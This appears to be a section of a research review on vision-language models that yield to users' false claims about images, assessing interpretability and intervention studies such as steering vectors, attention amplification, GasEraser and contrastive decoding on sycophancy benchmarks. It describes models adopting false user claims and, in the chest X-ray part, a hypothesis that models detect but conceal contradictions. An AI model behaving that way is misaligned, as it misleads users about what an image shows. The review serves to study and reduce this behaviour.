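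### Does the model encode the colour it fails to report?

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues used the same dataset to test whether a model that calls a blue banana yellow has failed to see the blue. In ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters, they applied the logit lens at the last position in each layer to compare the scores of the pictured colour and the object's usual colour. The pictured colour overtook the usual one between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. After the final layer, the pictured colour scored higher for 58% of 493 pictures in InternVL2-8B and for 96% in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B.

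Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then measured the distance between a model's activations for the recoloured picture and for its normal counterpart, at a layer before the pictured colour takes the lead. If the model had failed to encode the blue, this distance should be smaller in failures, where "yellow" won, than in successes. The ratio of the average distance in successes to that in failures was between 0.81 and 1.20, with no consistent direction. The distance also barely predicted individual outcomes, scoring 0.528 where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes on early layers were about equally confident in both groups, with average differences of at most 0.022. The team concludes that the models encode the colour but lose it later, when it competes with their stored knowledge, which the researchers call arbitration.

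The method of separating successes from failures weakens this conclusion. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the pictured colour ranked between 69th and 559th among possible next tokens, so these models were about to write some other word, perhaps "The". Comparing "blue" with "yellow" at that point may not show which colour the model would go on to name. By this comparison, InternVL2 failed on 212 of the 493 pictures. But in the steering experiment, its accuracy before steering was 83.6% on 293 of the same pictures, and at that rate it would make only about 81 errors on all 493. Many of the 212 may therefore be pictures whose colour InternVL2 did report, and equal encoding would be expected in those cases. The comparison is more trustworthy for LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, where the pictured colour ranked second or third on average, but these models had only 22 and 32 failures, with distance ratios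 of 1.00 and 1.09.

The measurements may also not be specific to colour, since any difference between two pictures affects the distance. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a better test, which suggests that their probes may have detected recoloured pictures without identifying the colour. They also report that the gap between the two final scores predicts success across seven models (ρ = 0.847), but this adds little because they define success as a gap in favour of the pictured colour.

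Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested more directly whether models encode what an image shows, by redrawing pictures from their activations. They used animals with the wrong number of legs, on which three small VLMs had near-zero accuracy. They trained an image generator to reconstruct ordinary photographs from the image tokens after the language model's final layer, then gave it the tokens of the altered animals. Two people counted the legs in the generated pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of them for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. A generator that had seen only normal animals would presumably have drawn the usual number of legs if the tokens had not encoded the altered one.

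However, tokens can preserve the outline of a five-legged horse without containing the number five, since the model still has to count the legs. *Seeing or Knowing?* attributes the errors to how models use what they have perceived, but a failure to count could also explain them. Counting is harder for these models than naming colours. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 VLMs averaged 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on pictures with altered counts, and most errors gave the usual number. A model that counts poorly might give the usual number without having worked out the right one.

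Part of Li and colleagues' finding should also hold when a user makes a false claim. In most models, a claim placed after the image leaves the image tokens unchanged, so the generator would redraw the same red car from either the neutral or the misled run. But the redrawing would not show whether "red" had reached the last position.

### Patching that makes correct answers wrong

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether the encoded colour affects the answer by patching 100 examples in each of nine models. They copied activations from a run on the normal picture into a run on the recoloured one. Copying them at every position changed 60–84% of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. This is the reverse of restoration, since a model shown a blue banana, for example, changes its answer from blue to yellow.

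None of the 900 patched runs changed in the opposite direction. The design makes this almost inevitable, because the donor picture shows a yellow banana and nothing in its activations would supply "blue". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues nevertheless take the result as confirmation of a one-way causal effect. The design also has no obvious donor for correcting a wrong answer. If a model calls a blue banana yellow, a second run on the same picture and question makes the same mistake. Experiments on false claims avoid this problem because the neutral run can serve as the donor.

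Copying only the image tokens produced at least 97% of the full effect in seven of the nine models, but 81% in InternVL2-8B and 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B. Copying only the text tokens changed 0–2% of answers, and copying only the last position changed 0–1%. At the chosen layer, most of the colour information was therefore still at the image tokens, where later layers would read it. Copying image tokens would not counteract a false claim that comes after the image.

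The last token position carries the colour information, but only in later layers. Lietzow and colleagues patched this position at every layer in five models, both in their main experiment and in a second version that kept the question fixed and changed the picture. In both versions, patching took effect over a stretch of 7 to 16 layers that began 52–76% of the way through the network. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer that last-token patching does not work in VLMs, which would be a problem for research on false claims because it depends heavily on the last position. But their result comes from a layer where the colour information had not yet moved to that position.

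The second version also qualifies their conclusion that models follow the picture by default and need a few attention heads to override it with stored knowledge. Ablating the heads they found by changing the question had little effect on picture-based answers. Ablating heads they found by changing the picture altered 40.6% of these answers in Qwen-VL 3B and 32.1% in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, but only 1.8% in PaliGemma 10B. Picture-based answers therefore seemed robust partly because the heads tested had been chosen for their response to the question. Of the heads found by changing the picture, 61% also appeared in the main experiment.

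Many of the heads from the main experiment seem to help select a source rather than promote a particular colour. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they gave image tokens 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention when the question was about the picture. Only a few late heads directly raised the colour's score. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with other strange pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Across the five models, they again found 66 of the 74 heads that promoted the switch between sources. The new sets contained only 17 to 33 pictures per model, but heads that respond only to colour could hardly explain this result. A false claim might act through some of the same heads by drawing their attention away from the image, but this experiment included no false claims.

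### Adding the difference between altered and normal pictures

For steering, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues averaged activations over all token positions and computed

d = mean of h for recoloured pictures − mean of h for normal pictures.

They built the vector from 200 examples and tested it on the other 293. In each test, they added α · d, with α between 0 and 3, to every position at one layer, including the positions of the words the model was generating.

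A second version uses a sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation into a list of features and reconstructs the activation from that list. If h is the activation, the features z and the reconstruction ĥ are

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list here was four times as long as h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.04‖z‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, which encourages individual features to capture specific properties.

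Nooralahzadeh and colleagues selected 50 features that were more active for recoloured pictures and 50 that were more active for normal ones, favouring those with a larger effect on the reconstruction. They raised the first group to give a modified list z′ and lowered the second group in the same list. If D(z) is the reconstruction from z, the steered activation is

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z).

This adds only the effect of the changed features. In pilot tests, replacing h with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced accuracy by 2–5% because the reconstruction loses some information.

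The table gives the best layer for each model and method. The last column is a restoration rate calculated from the published counts, and its denominator is the number of answers that were wrong before steering.

| Model | Method and layer | Accuracy before → after (%) | Answers improved | Answers degraded | Restoration rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mean difference, 12 | 86.0 → 87.4 | 6 | 2 | 15 |
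| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Autoencoder, 4 | 86.0 → 88.1 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| InternVL2-8B | Mean difference, 3 | 83.6 → 87.0 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| InternVL2-8B | Autoencoder, 3 | 83.6 → 87.4 | 14 | 3 | 29 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Mean difference, 6 | 88.4 → 91.8 | 11 | 1 | 32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Autoencoder, 3 | 88.4 → 90.4 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

The gains of 1.4 to 3.8 points come from a small number of pictures. In three of the six rows, a sign test would find a significant difference between improvements and degradations (p < 0.05) if that row had been the only setting tried. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried five layers and several strengths for each method, and they appear to have chosen the best using the test pictures. They also report no comparison with random directions. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that steering can correct a minority of colour errors, but no reliable estimate of how many.

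Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, adding the mean-difference vector gained 3.4 points at layer 3, 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, nothing at layer 19 and 0.3 at layer 26. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that steering has to happen before the image and the model's knowledge compete. A more specific explanation is that an early change alters the image tokens before later positions take information from them, and most of that transfer is over by the late layers. Adding the vector only at the last position had no effect.

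That last result seems to conflict with *Pixels Versus Priors*, where steering only the last position changed most colour answers, but the two vectors contain different information. Golovanevsky and colleagues' vector represents the difference between asking about this strawberry and asking about most strawberries, which is useful at the position where the model chooses its answer. The vector from recoloured and normal pictures averages over blue bananas, orange elephants and many other objects, so much of the information about any one colour cancels out. The remaining information may be that an object has an unusual colour or that someone has edited the picture, so the name "visual-truth direction" probably overstates what this vector contains.

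### Learning a direction for image or memory

Li and colleagues trained a direction instead of subtracting averages. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, covers colour, count, size, weight, and the time or place of a scene. Two runs share the same image and question, but one prompt tells the model to consider only the image and the other tells it to ignore the image. At the last position, they copied the activation's component along a unit vector u from one run to the other. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted u until copying this component made the model give the answer from the run it was copied from.

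Once they had u, they could steer without a donor by setting the component to a constant c:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u.

Setting the component along u to one constant favours the image, and setting it to another favours stored knowledge. The distance an activation moves therefore depends on its original component, whereas subtracting a fixed amount moves every activation equally. In the earlier two-dimensional example of an agreement direction, the unit vector was (0.6, 0.8), and the misled activation (5, 5) had a component of 7 along it. Setting that component to 2 gives (2, 1), which restores "red" just as subtracting 5 units did. The neutral mean (1, 2) has a component of 2.2, so setting it to 2 moves the mean only to (0.88, 1.84), whereas subtracting 5 units moved it to (−2, −2). Setting the component can thus correct a misled run with little effect on a neutral one, provided that neutral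 activations already have components along u close to the chosen constant.

The unmodified models followed both instructions too rarely to show where they chose between image and memory, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on the task and used patching to find the layers involved. In all six models, the choice settled within a narrow band of layers, and the depth of that band depended on the architecture. The researchers then learned u in the fine-tuned models and applied it to the originals, where it improved control over which source the answer followed, even when the prompt contained no instruction. This transfer suggests that fine-tuning used something the original models already contained. But training u directly on the desired answers rewards any direction that produces them, so its success does not show that the original models use u to make this choice.

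WhatIfVis also has a version in which a sentence states the same unusual fact as the picture. The models followed requests to use or ignore the sentence much more reliably than requests to use or ignore the picture, and this gap widened with model size. Both versions test conflicts between new information and stored knowledge, so neither tests a false claim about a photograph, where a sentence conflicts with a picture.

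### Marking which source a fact came from

A model might resist a false claim better if its activations recorded that "red" came from the image and "blue" from text. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) studied this kind of record in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*. They gave eleven VLMs a picture with an unrelated caption and asked for the content of either the picture or the caption. They measured selectivity, the share of valid replies that report the requested source minus the share that report the other. Selectivity ranges from 1, when the model always uses the requested source, to −1, when it always uses the other.

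They then trained two vectors to make the model confuse the sources. At a chosen layer, they added one to the picture's positions and the other to the caption's. On 100 new examples, this pushed the selectivity of Qwen2.5-VL-32B below zero in the early and middle layers. Adding the vectors to the markers that label the picture and caption lowered selectivity further, to nearly −1. The effect weakened in later layers, and Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-14B showed similar trends.

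These vectors create errors, and Hua and colleagues did not try correcting a misled answer with such vectors. A related result suggests why correction might be difficult. When they deleted or swapped the source markers, the three models they examined in detail could still report the picture's content, but they reported the caption only at about chance. Image tokens are easy to recognise, whereas a caption looks like any other text. A user's false claim usually has no marker of its own, so a model may not clearly represent "blue" as something that only the user said.

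### Would these directions help against a false claim?

Suppose a user shows the model an ordinary yellow banana and says it is blue. The picture and the model's training both support "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' vector points from normal pictures towards pictures with unexpected colours, so adding it might make "blue" more likely. Subtracting it could restore "yellow", but by strengthening the model's expectation that bananas are yellow, without making the model use the picture more. For a red car, where the model has no strong expectation about colour, neither adding nor subtracting the vector has a predictable effect.

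An experimenter could distinguish these sources by showing the model a blue banana and having the user claim that it is green. A steered model that returns to "blue" has probably used the picture, while one that outputs "yellow" has used its stored knowledge of bananas. Visual CounterFact contains suitable pictures, so the experiment would only need to add the user's false claim.

A false claim also reaches the answer by a different route from stored knowledge. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues ablated help the model answer from what it learned in training, but the claim is in the prompt. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) examined VLMs given text that contradicted a stored fact. When the prompt named the subject, early-layer attention to the text weakened recall of the fact in later feed-forward blocks. When a picture showed the subject instead, this suppression was weaker and the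 models relied more on stored knowledge. An intervention designed to weaken stored knowledge may therefore not reduce the influence of a user's false claim.

The vectors from *Pixels Versus Priors* and *Seeing or Knowing?* are closer to what is needed because both papers keep the picture fixed and change only the words. An experimenter could adapt them by keeping the false claim in both prompts and contrasting the instruction "Answer from the picture" with "Answer from what I told you". The resulting vector would represent a preference for the picture over the user's claim. Some work on chest X-rays has instead steered along a direction for conflict between scan and report, but detecting a conflict does not by itself determine which of the two the model should follow.

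A vector built from two instructions should at least outperform the instruction itself. In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested how well instructions work by telling three small VLMs to answer from a picture when its caption contradicted it. They then edited the picture to show a third value, different from both the original and the caption, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, at least 10% of the initially correct answers did not, and in nine of them at least 25% did not. On one benchmark, Gemma-3-4B answered 33.6% of questions correctly before the edit, but only 15.0% correctly both before and after it.

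Dassen and colleagues got better control by adding a new word for "use the image" to the model's vocabulary and training only its vector. This resembles steering at the input, though the vector occupies its own position instead of changing existing activations. Their image edit would also be a good test of steering against a false claim. If the user says a red car is blue and the steered model still answers "red", the experimenter can replace the car with a green one, keep the claim and the steering vector unchanged, and see whether the answer becomes "green".

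## Does amplifying visual attention or features help?

Amplification increases the image's influence on the answer without specifying what the image shows. Like steering, it needs no neutral run for each new question, and unlike key-frame selection, it leaves the input unchanged. In tests on false claims, one version recovered between a fifth and a half of the accuracy that three VLMs had lost. Another made LLaVA-1.5 resist false claims more often, but the model then resisted true corrections just as much.

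### Raising the image's share of attention

The softmax function computes an attention head's weights from its raw scores s(j) for the earlier positions j:

w(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k)).

Because the weights sum to one, the image can gain attention only if the text loses some. Suppose a head gives the image tokens 0.1 of its attention and the text 0.9. Doubling every image weight gives 0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 1.1, and dividing by 1.1 gives about 0.18 and 0.82. In general, multiplying the image weights by c changes the image's share from r to

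r′ = cr / (1 − r + cr),

so this head would need c = 9 to split its attention equally. Adding log c to every image score before the softmax has exactly the same effect. Some researchers instead multiply the weights after the softmax and do not renormalize them. Doubling then doubles what the head takes from the image and leaves what it takes from the text unchanged.

An experimenter can also scale features, for example by multiplying an attention head's output by a constant. Scaling the whole residual stream at the image tokens has less effect than one might expect, because most current language models normalize each vector before passing it to a layer.

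### MM-SY: less agreement, true or false

*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-SY, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions about images, 150 for each of ten tasks. After a correct first answer, the user asks for a particular wrong option in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone. On average, LLaVA-1.5 adopted the user's option 94.6% of the time and GPT-4V 39.4%. Some of these changes may be on questions the model could not answer correctly by itself, because the transcripts seem to have contained a correct first answer whether or not the model had given it. Every published task rate is a multiple of 1/150, even for BLIP-2, which answered only 71.9% of the questions correctly. This suggests that the rates include questions the models got wrong.

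To amplify the image, Li and colleagues changed the scores of the image tokens before the softmax,

s′ = s + λ|s|,

and left the text scores alone. They set λ to 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.4 for BLIP-2 and 1.1 for InstructBLIP. They also tried a system prompt that told the model to be confident, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. Both kinds of training included examples in which the model should accept a true correction.

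The table gives percentages. In the last column, the model's first answer was wrong and the user said so without naming the right one.

| Model and remedy | First-turn accuracy | Accepts false claim | Accepts true correction | Corrects itself without being told the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| + prompt | 84.7 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 8.7 |
| + fine-tuning | 88.1 | 25.4 | 42.1 | 24.6 |
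| + DPO | 84.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| + amplification, layers 1–16 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 1.4 | not given |
| + amplification, layers 16–32 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 10.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 71.9 | 38.3 | 25.6 | 11.2 |
| + amplification, layers 16–32 | 71.5 | 34.3 | 24.5 | 2.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 78.0 | 68.8 | 71.4 | 2.7 |
| + amplification, layers 16–32 | 69.7 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 15.2 |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | 93.2 | 90.6 | 98.6 | 33.0 |
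| + prompt | 93.1 | 77.7 | 94.7 | 25.5 |
| + fine-tuning | 92.1 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| + DPO | 93.7 | 13.2 | 29.7 | 35.2 |

Amplifying the early layers of LLaVA-1.5 reduced its first-turn accuracy almost to chance, which accounts for the low rate of agreement in that row.

Amplifying the later layers left LLaVA-1.5's first answers intact and cut its acceptance of false claims by 30.2 points, but it also cut its acceptance of true corrections by 31.6 points. The gap between these two rates narrowed from 4.0 to 2.6 points. It should have widened if the model had used the image to decide whether to accept the user's answer. InstructBLIP's acceptance rates fell by 9.2 and 9.4 points, respectively, and it also lost accuracy on the first turn. If accepting a false claim and refusing a true correction are equally bad, amplification helps LLaVA-1.5 only when fewer than about 49% of objections are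 correct.

Other remedies did better on this measure. With the system prompt, InternVL-1.5 accepted 12.9 points fewer false claims and 3.9 points fewer true corrections. Fine-tuning widened LLaVA-1.5's gap to 16.7 points, although it made the model refuse most true corrections. DPO almost stopped LLaVA-1.5 from changing its answer at all.

The strongest evidence for amplification is in the last column, where the model is told only "that's wrong" and has to find the right option itself. LLaVA-1.5 improved by 7.3 points and InstructBLIP by 12.5, while BLIP-2 got worse. But a model that switched at random to one of the three other options would be right a third of the time, so LLaVA-1.5 could reach 10.3% by switching at random in 31% of cases. Li and colleagues do not report how often the models switched.

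Li and colleagues arrived at amplification by comparing the original LLaVA-1.5 with its fine-tuned and DPO-trained versions. From about layer 15 onwards, the fine-tuned version gave each image token more attention relative to each text token than the original did, and the DPO version gave it still more. They conclude that too little visual attention in the later layers contributes to sycophancy. Yet the DPO version accepted only 1.7% of true corrections. Greater attention to the image accompanied ignoring the user, and the comparison cannot show that it also accompanied better use of the image.

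### GasEraser: taking attention from tokens that waste it

Attention sinks are tokens that attract a great deal of attention but contribute almost nothing to the output. Researchers find them by looking for unusually large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. *Don't Deceive Me* (Jiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents GasEraser, a method that moves attention from these tokens to the image. In selected heads of the first 16 layers, it multiplies the attention weights on text sinks by 0.6 and divides the freed attention among the image tokens in proportion to what each already receives.

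Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the image, 0.5 to text sinks and 0.4 to the rest of the text. GasEraser lowers the sinks' share to 0.3 and raises the image's to 0.3, leaving the rest of the text at 0.4. The head therefore attends to the false claim as much as before, unless the claim's words are sinks. This is a useful difference from MM-SY's amplification, where any increase in attention to the image also reduces attention to the claim.

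Jiao and colleagues tested GasEraser on GaslightingBench, which has 1,287 multiple-choice questions in 20 categories. In each one, the user makes a false statement after the model's first answer. Jiao and colleagues changed the benchmark's second turn so that the model had to pick an option. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before claim | After claim | After claim, with GasEraser | Lost accuracy recovered |
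|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.25 | 24.71 | 43.28 | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 65.89 | 19.81 | 35.60 | 34% |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.90 | 33.40 | 41.49 | 19% |

The last column is a net figure rather than a restoration rate because it does not separate answers that changed back from first answers that were wrong. Accuracy before the claim is identical with and without GasEraser in all three models, which suggests that Jiao and colleagues switched it on only for the second turn. If so, the results do not show whether it lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. The experiments also did not include true corrections, so GasEraser could have the same drawback as MM-SY's amplification.

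Taking attention from text sinks produced nearly all of the gain. When Jiao and colleagues took it from image sinks instead, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 25.87% and LLaVA-1.6 fell to 14.60%, below its score without intervention. When they took it from all text tokens, LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.45%, less than with the full method. If the method worked mainly by hiding the user's words, taking attention from all the text should have worked better.

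GasEraser worked best in the first 16 layers of LLaVA-1.5, the same layers in which MM-SY's amplification reduced that model to guessing. The size of the change probably explains the difference. GasEraser moves a limited amount of attention in some heads and preserves the relative weights of the image tokens that receive it, whereas MM-SY's formula changes those relative weights in every head. In the early layers, text positions can also still collect information from the image for later layers to use. But neither paper tested the other's method in matched conditions, so the right depth for amplification remains uncertain.

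Changing the prompt worked as well as GasEraser or better. When Jiao and colleagues asked the models to judge whether the user's statement was correct or wrong, accuracy after the claim was 42.91% for LLaVA-1.5, 50.81% for LLaVA-1.6 and 70.57% for InternVL2 without GasEraser. Adding GasEraser raised accuracy by a further 0.39 to 2.47 points. However, every statement is false, as in Shah and colleagues' test, so a tendency to reject statements may explain part of the prompt's success.

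### Scaling chosen heads

Amplifying a few heads should do less damage than amplifying whole layers, if the experimenter can find heads that carry relevant visual information. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, looked for such heads using pictures of implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. The model had to complete "The wolf is howling at the", where "moon" matches its stored knowledge and "sun" matches the picture.

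Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to select 20 heads that favoured the picture and 20 that favoured stored knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 61% of the picture heads' attention at the last position went to image tokens, compared with 29% for the knowledge heads and 22% for the average head. They then scaled the attention weights after the softmax, at the last position only. To favour knowledge, they multiplied the picture heads' weights on the image by (1 − λ) and the knowledge heads' weights on the text by (1 + λ). A negative λ favours the picture.

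"Factual accuracy" here counts answers that match the model's knowledge but contradict the picture, such as "moon". Without intervention, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the factual answer in 27% of 436 examples. Scaling attention heads towards knowledge raised this by 47 points, to 74%, while scaling them towards the picture lowered it by 11 points, to 16%. Applying the same scaling to 100 random heads had no substantial effect.

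These heads seem to take information from the relevant part of the picture. Removing the 10–30% of patches that they attended to most pushed LLaVA-NeXT strongly towards the factual answer, while removing random patches had little effect. In Gemma-3-12B, their attention was typically 4.4 times as dense on the odd object as on the background, though only 20 images were measured. But they are not general vision heads, because suppressing their attention to the image left accuracy on POPE unchanged in both models, while removing the image reduced it to chance. Ortu and colleagues infer that the model relies on these heads when the picture conflicts with its knowledge. No one has tested whether it also relies on them when a user contradicts the picture.

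Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of single heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 10 at the last position, in the same contradictory-caption experiments where they found router heads. Scaling a head that promotes the image's content improved accuracy on questions about the image by 3.7 to 12.9 points across all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 47.5%, so the model still answered more than half the questions incorrectly. The same change reduced accuracy on questions about the caption by 7.7 to 34.6 points.

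A head that always promotes the image causes errors whenever the text is the right source. A user may correctly tell the model something that the picture cannot show, such as when it was taken, and amplifying the head would make the model less likely to use that information. Scaling a router head mostly avoided this problem. It raised scores by 1.4 to 9.9 points on questions about the image and changed them by −4.9 to +6.3 points on questions about the caption. When a user makes a false claim, though, a router head may have no clear source to promote.

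Hua and colleagues also give some evidence about what amplification changes. On one of their datasets, linear probes could read both the image's label and the caption's label from the later layers with high accuracy, whichever source the question asked about, but the dominant label varied. To measure this, they clustered the activations and checked whether the clusters followed the image labels or the caption labels. In the last layer, this measure correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.94), and scaling the image head shifted it towards the image labels. The correlation is less informative than it looks, because the last layer's activations determine the model's answer and will naturally cluster by that answer.

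### Why more attention can strengthen the wrong content

A head's weights determine how much it takes from each position, but the effect on the answer also depends on what it finds there. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, express this as

effect of the image ≈ Σ w(j) · g(j), summed over the image tokens,

where g(j) is how strongly the content at token j pushes towards a given answer. The image's share of attention is Σ w(j), which leaves out g(j) entirely. A head can attend mostly to the image and still have no effect on the answer, or push it the wrong way.

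Suppose the red car is under a blue sky and the user says the car is blue. The table shows a head that attends to both the car and the sky. Positive numbers favour "red" over "blue".

| | Car | Sky | Text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Push per unit of attention | +3 | −2 | −1 | |
| Contribution | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| Contribution after doubling and renormalizing | +0.16 | −0.25 | −0.82 | −0.91 |

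Doubling the image weights strengthens the contributions of the car and the sky by the same factor. The image's net contribution, which was already slightly towards "blue" at −0.05, moves further in that direction, to −0.09. The total still moves towards "red", but only because the text has lost attention. Amplification can therefore raise the restoration rate even while making the image's contribution worse.

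Cheng and colleagues also make the reverse point, that lowering the attention score of any text token raises the image's share of attention even if no image score changes. A larger share may therefore reflect lower text scores rather than better use of the image. An experimenter could separate the two by taking the same amount of attention from the text and giving it to a meaningless filler token. If the correct answer returned just as often, the added attention to the image would not have been responsible.

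Another problem with MM-SY's formula is that it depends on the size of each score but not on its sign. The table shows the effect on four image tokens.

| Score before | Score after, λ = 0.9 | Score after, λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| −4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The token at −4 has the lowest attention score, yet it gains the most. With λ = 0.9, its weight before normalization grows by a factor of about 37, compared with 6 for the token at 2. With λ = 1.1, the value used for InstructBLIP, the order of the tokens with negative scores reverses, so the one with the lowest original score gets the most attention among them. How much this matters depends on how many image tokens have negative scores, which Li and colleagues do not report.

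GasEraser's results suggest that indiscriminate amplification doesn't help. When Jiao and colleagues applied the method to all heads instead of selected ones, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after the claim was 24.86%, almost the same as the 24.71% without intervention. They attribute this to the method strengthening relevant and irrelevant visual content equally. Their selection rule is hard to interpret, though. They describe the chosen heads as vision-centred, but the published conditions pick heads that direct at most 60% of their attention to the image, and at least a small part of that to image sinks.

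### Weakening only the text

Cheng and colleagues' causal route gating leaves the visual contribution alone and reduces the text's contribution where the two disagree. Each head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so it splits exactly into a part taken from image tokens and a part taken from text tokens. They then estimate how each part affects a decision score, such as the log-probability of the word the model is about to write:

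effect of a part = score with both parts − score with that part removed.

Computing this would take two extra runs per head, so the method approximates all the effects at once from the gradient of the score. It leaves a head unchanged if its two parts push in the same direction. Among heads whose parts conflict, it picks those with the smallest visual effect relative to the text effect.

If the model is about to write "blue" and a head's text part promotes that word while its image part opposes it, strong gating scales the text part to between 0 and 0.5 of its original size. If the image part supports the word and the text part opposes it, milder gating scales the text part to between 0.5 and 1 of its original size. The image part keeps its full strength in both cases.

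Cheng and colleagues tested this on benchmarks of object hallucination, in which no user makes a false claim. Averaged over POPE's three settings, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.7%. In longer image descriptions, the share that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%, while the descriptions became slightly longer and mentioned about as many real objects. Each word took 2.27 times as long to produce.

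The method could fail on false claims in two ways. First, text positions already contain information from the image by the middle layers, but the method counts a head that reads "red" from one of them as reading text. Gating could therefore remove visual evidence along with the claim. Second, for yes/no questions, Cheng and colleagues use a different score, the margin of "Yes" over "No", so the strong gating applies only where text pushes towards "Yes" and the image towards "No". That suits POPE, where the typical error is to report an absent object. But if a user denied that a visible dog was there, the text would push towards "No" and receive only the mild gating.

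### Subtracting the claim's effect from the output

Contrastive decoding applies a similar idea to the final logits and needs no access to attention heads. In *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added false hints to questions from five benchmarks, for example "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." A language model rewrites each question neutrally, the VLM processes both versions with the same image, and the two sets of logits are combined:

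logit = (1 + α) · logit(neutral) − α · logit(misled).

Zhao and colleagues increase α when the two versions' predictions differ more. They also filter out implausible words and adjust the logits for how emotional the question is.

For the red car, the margin between "red" and "blue" becomes

Δcombined = Δneutral + α(Δneutral − Δmisled).

With a neutral margin of 4, a misled margin of −2 and α = 0.5, the resulting margin is 7. With α = 0, the margin is 4, which is already enough to produce the answer "red". If the neutral run gives the right answer, rewriting the question neutrally is enough to restore it, and the subtraction only adds confidence.

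The subtraction can also correct an answer that the neutral run gets wrong. If the model slightly favours "blue" without the claim, with a margin of −0.5, and strongly favours it with the claim, at −4, then with α = 0.5 the combined margin is 1.25 and the answer becomes "red". This happens because the subtraction moves the model away from the user's suggestion, which in these tests was always wrong, and not because the model sees the car better. Zhao and colleagues report that their method often scored higher on misleading questions than the models did on neutral ones, and this effect could explain some of that advantage, particularly for yes/no questions. The same effect can make a correct answer wrong when the user's claim is true. If the neutral margin is 0.5 and a user who correctly says "red" raises it to 4, the combined margin is −1.25 and the answer changes to "blue".

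Newer methods outperform an older form of contrastive decoding that compares the original image with a distorted one. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, that form averaged 84.7%, and PAI, the attention-amplifying method that inspired MM-SY's formula, averaged 84.9%. A method that steers hidden activations reached 86.5%, and causal route gating reached 87.7%. For false user claims, Guo and colleagues' VIPER still neutralizes the user's message but drops contrastive decoding's subtraction, which avoids the bias against whatever the user says.

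## What does it mean when no intervention restores the answer?

In most experiments so far, an intervention restored at least some image-consistent answers, but Eldagla and colleagues tried several on chest X-rays and recovered almost none. They conclude that the models were uncertain about the X-rays rather than concealing a contradiction they had detected. That follows only if the same interventions would have exposed a concealed contradiction, which is doubtful for several reasons.

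### Four models that never contradict a report

Eldagla and colleagues gave each model a frontal chest X-ray with a radiology report and asked whether the image supported the report. The model had to start its reply with SUPPORTS, CONTRADICTS or INCONCLUSIVE and then give a reason. There were three kinds of mismatch: 257 normal X-rays with a report of an abnormality, 481 abnormal X-rays with a normal report, and 234 abnormal X-rays with the most similar normal report. The table gives the range of percentages for each verdict across the three kinds.

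| Model | SUPPORTS | CONTRADICTS | INCONCLUSIVE | No valid verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.4–39.3 | 0 | 0 | 60.7–78.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.4–74.4 | 0 | 0 | 25.6–50.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.2–100 | 0 | 0–0.8 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.0–99.1 | 0 | 0.4–14.8 | 0–6.2 |

One explanation, which Eldagla and colleagues call the sycophancy mask hypothesis, is that the models detect the conflict but suppress it in their answers. The alternative is that they never determine whether the image and the report disagree. The researchers ran further tests on InternVL2-8B to decide between the two.

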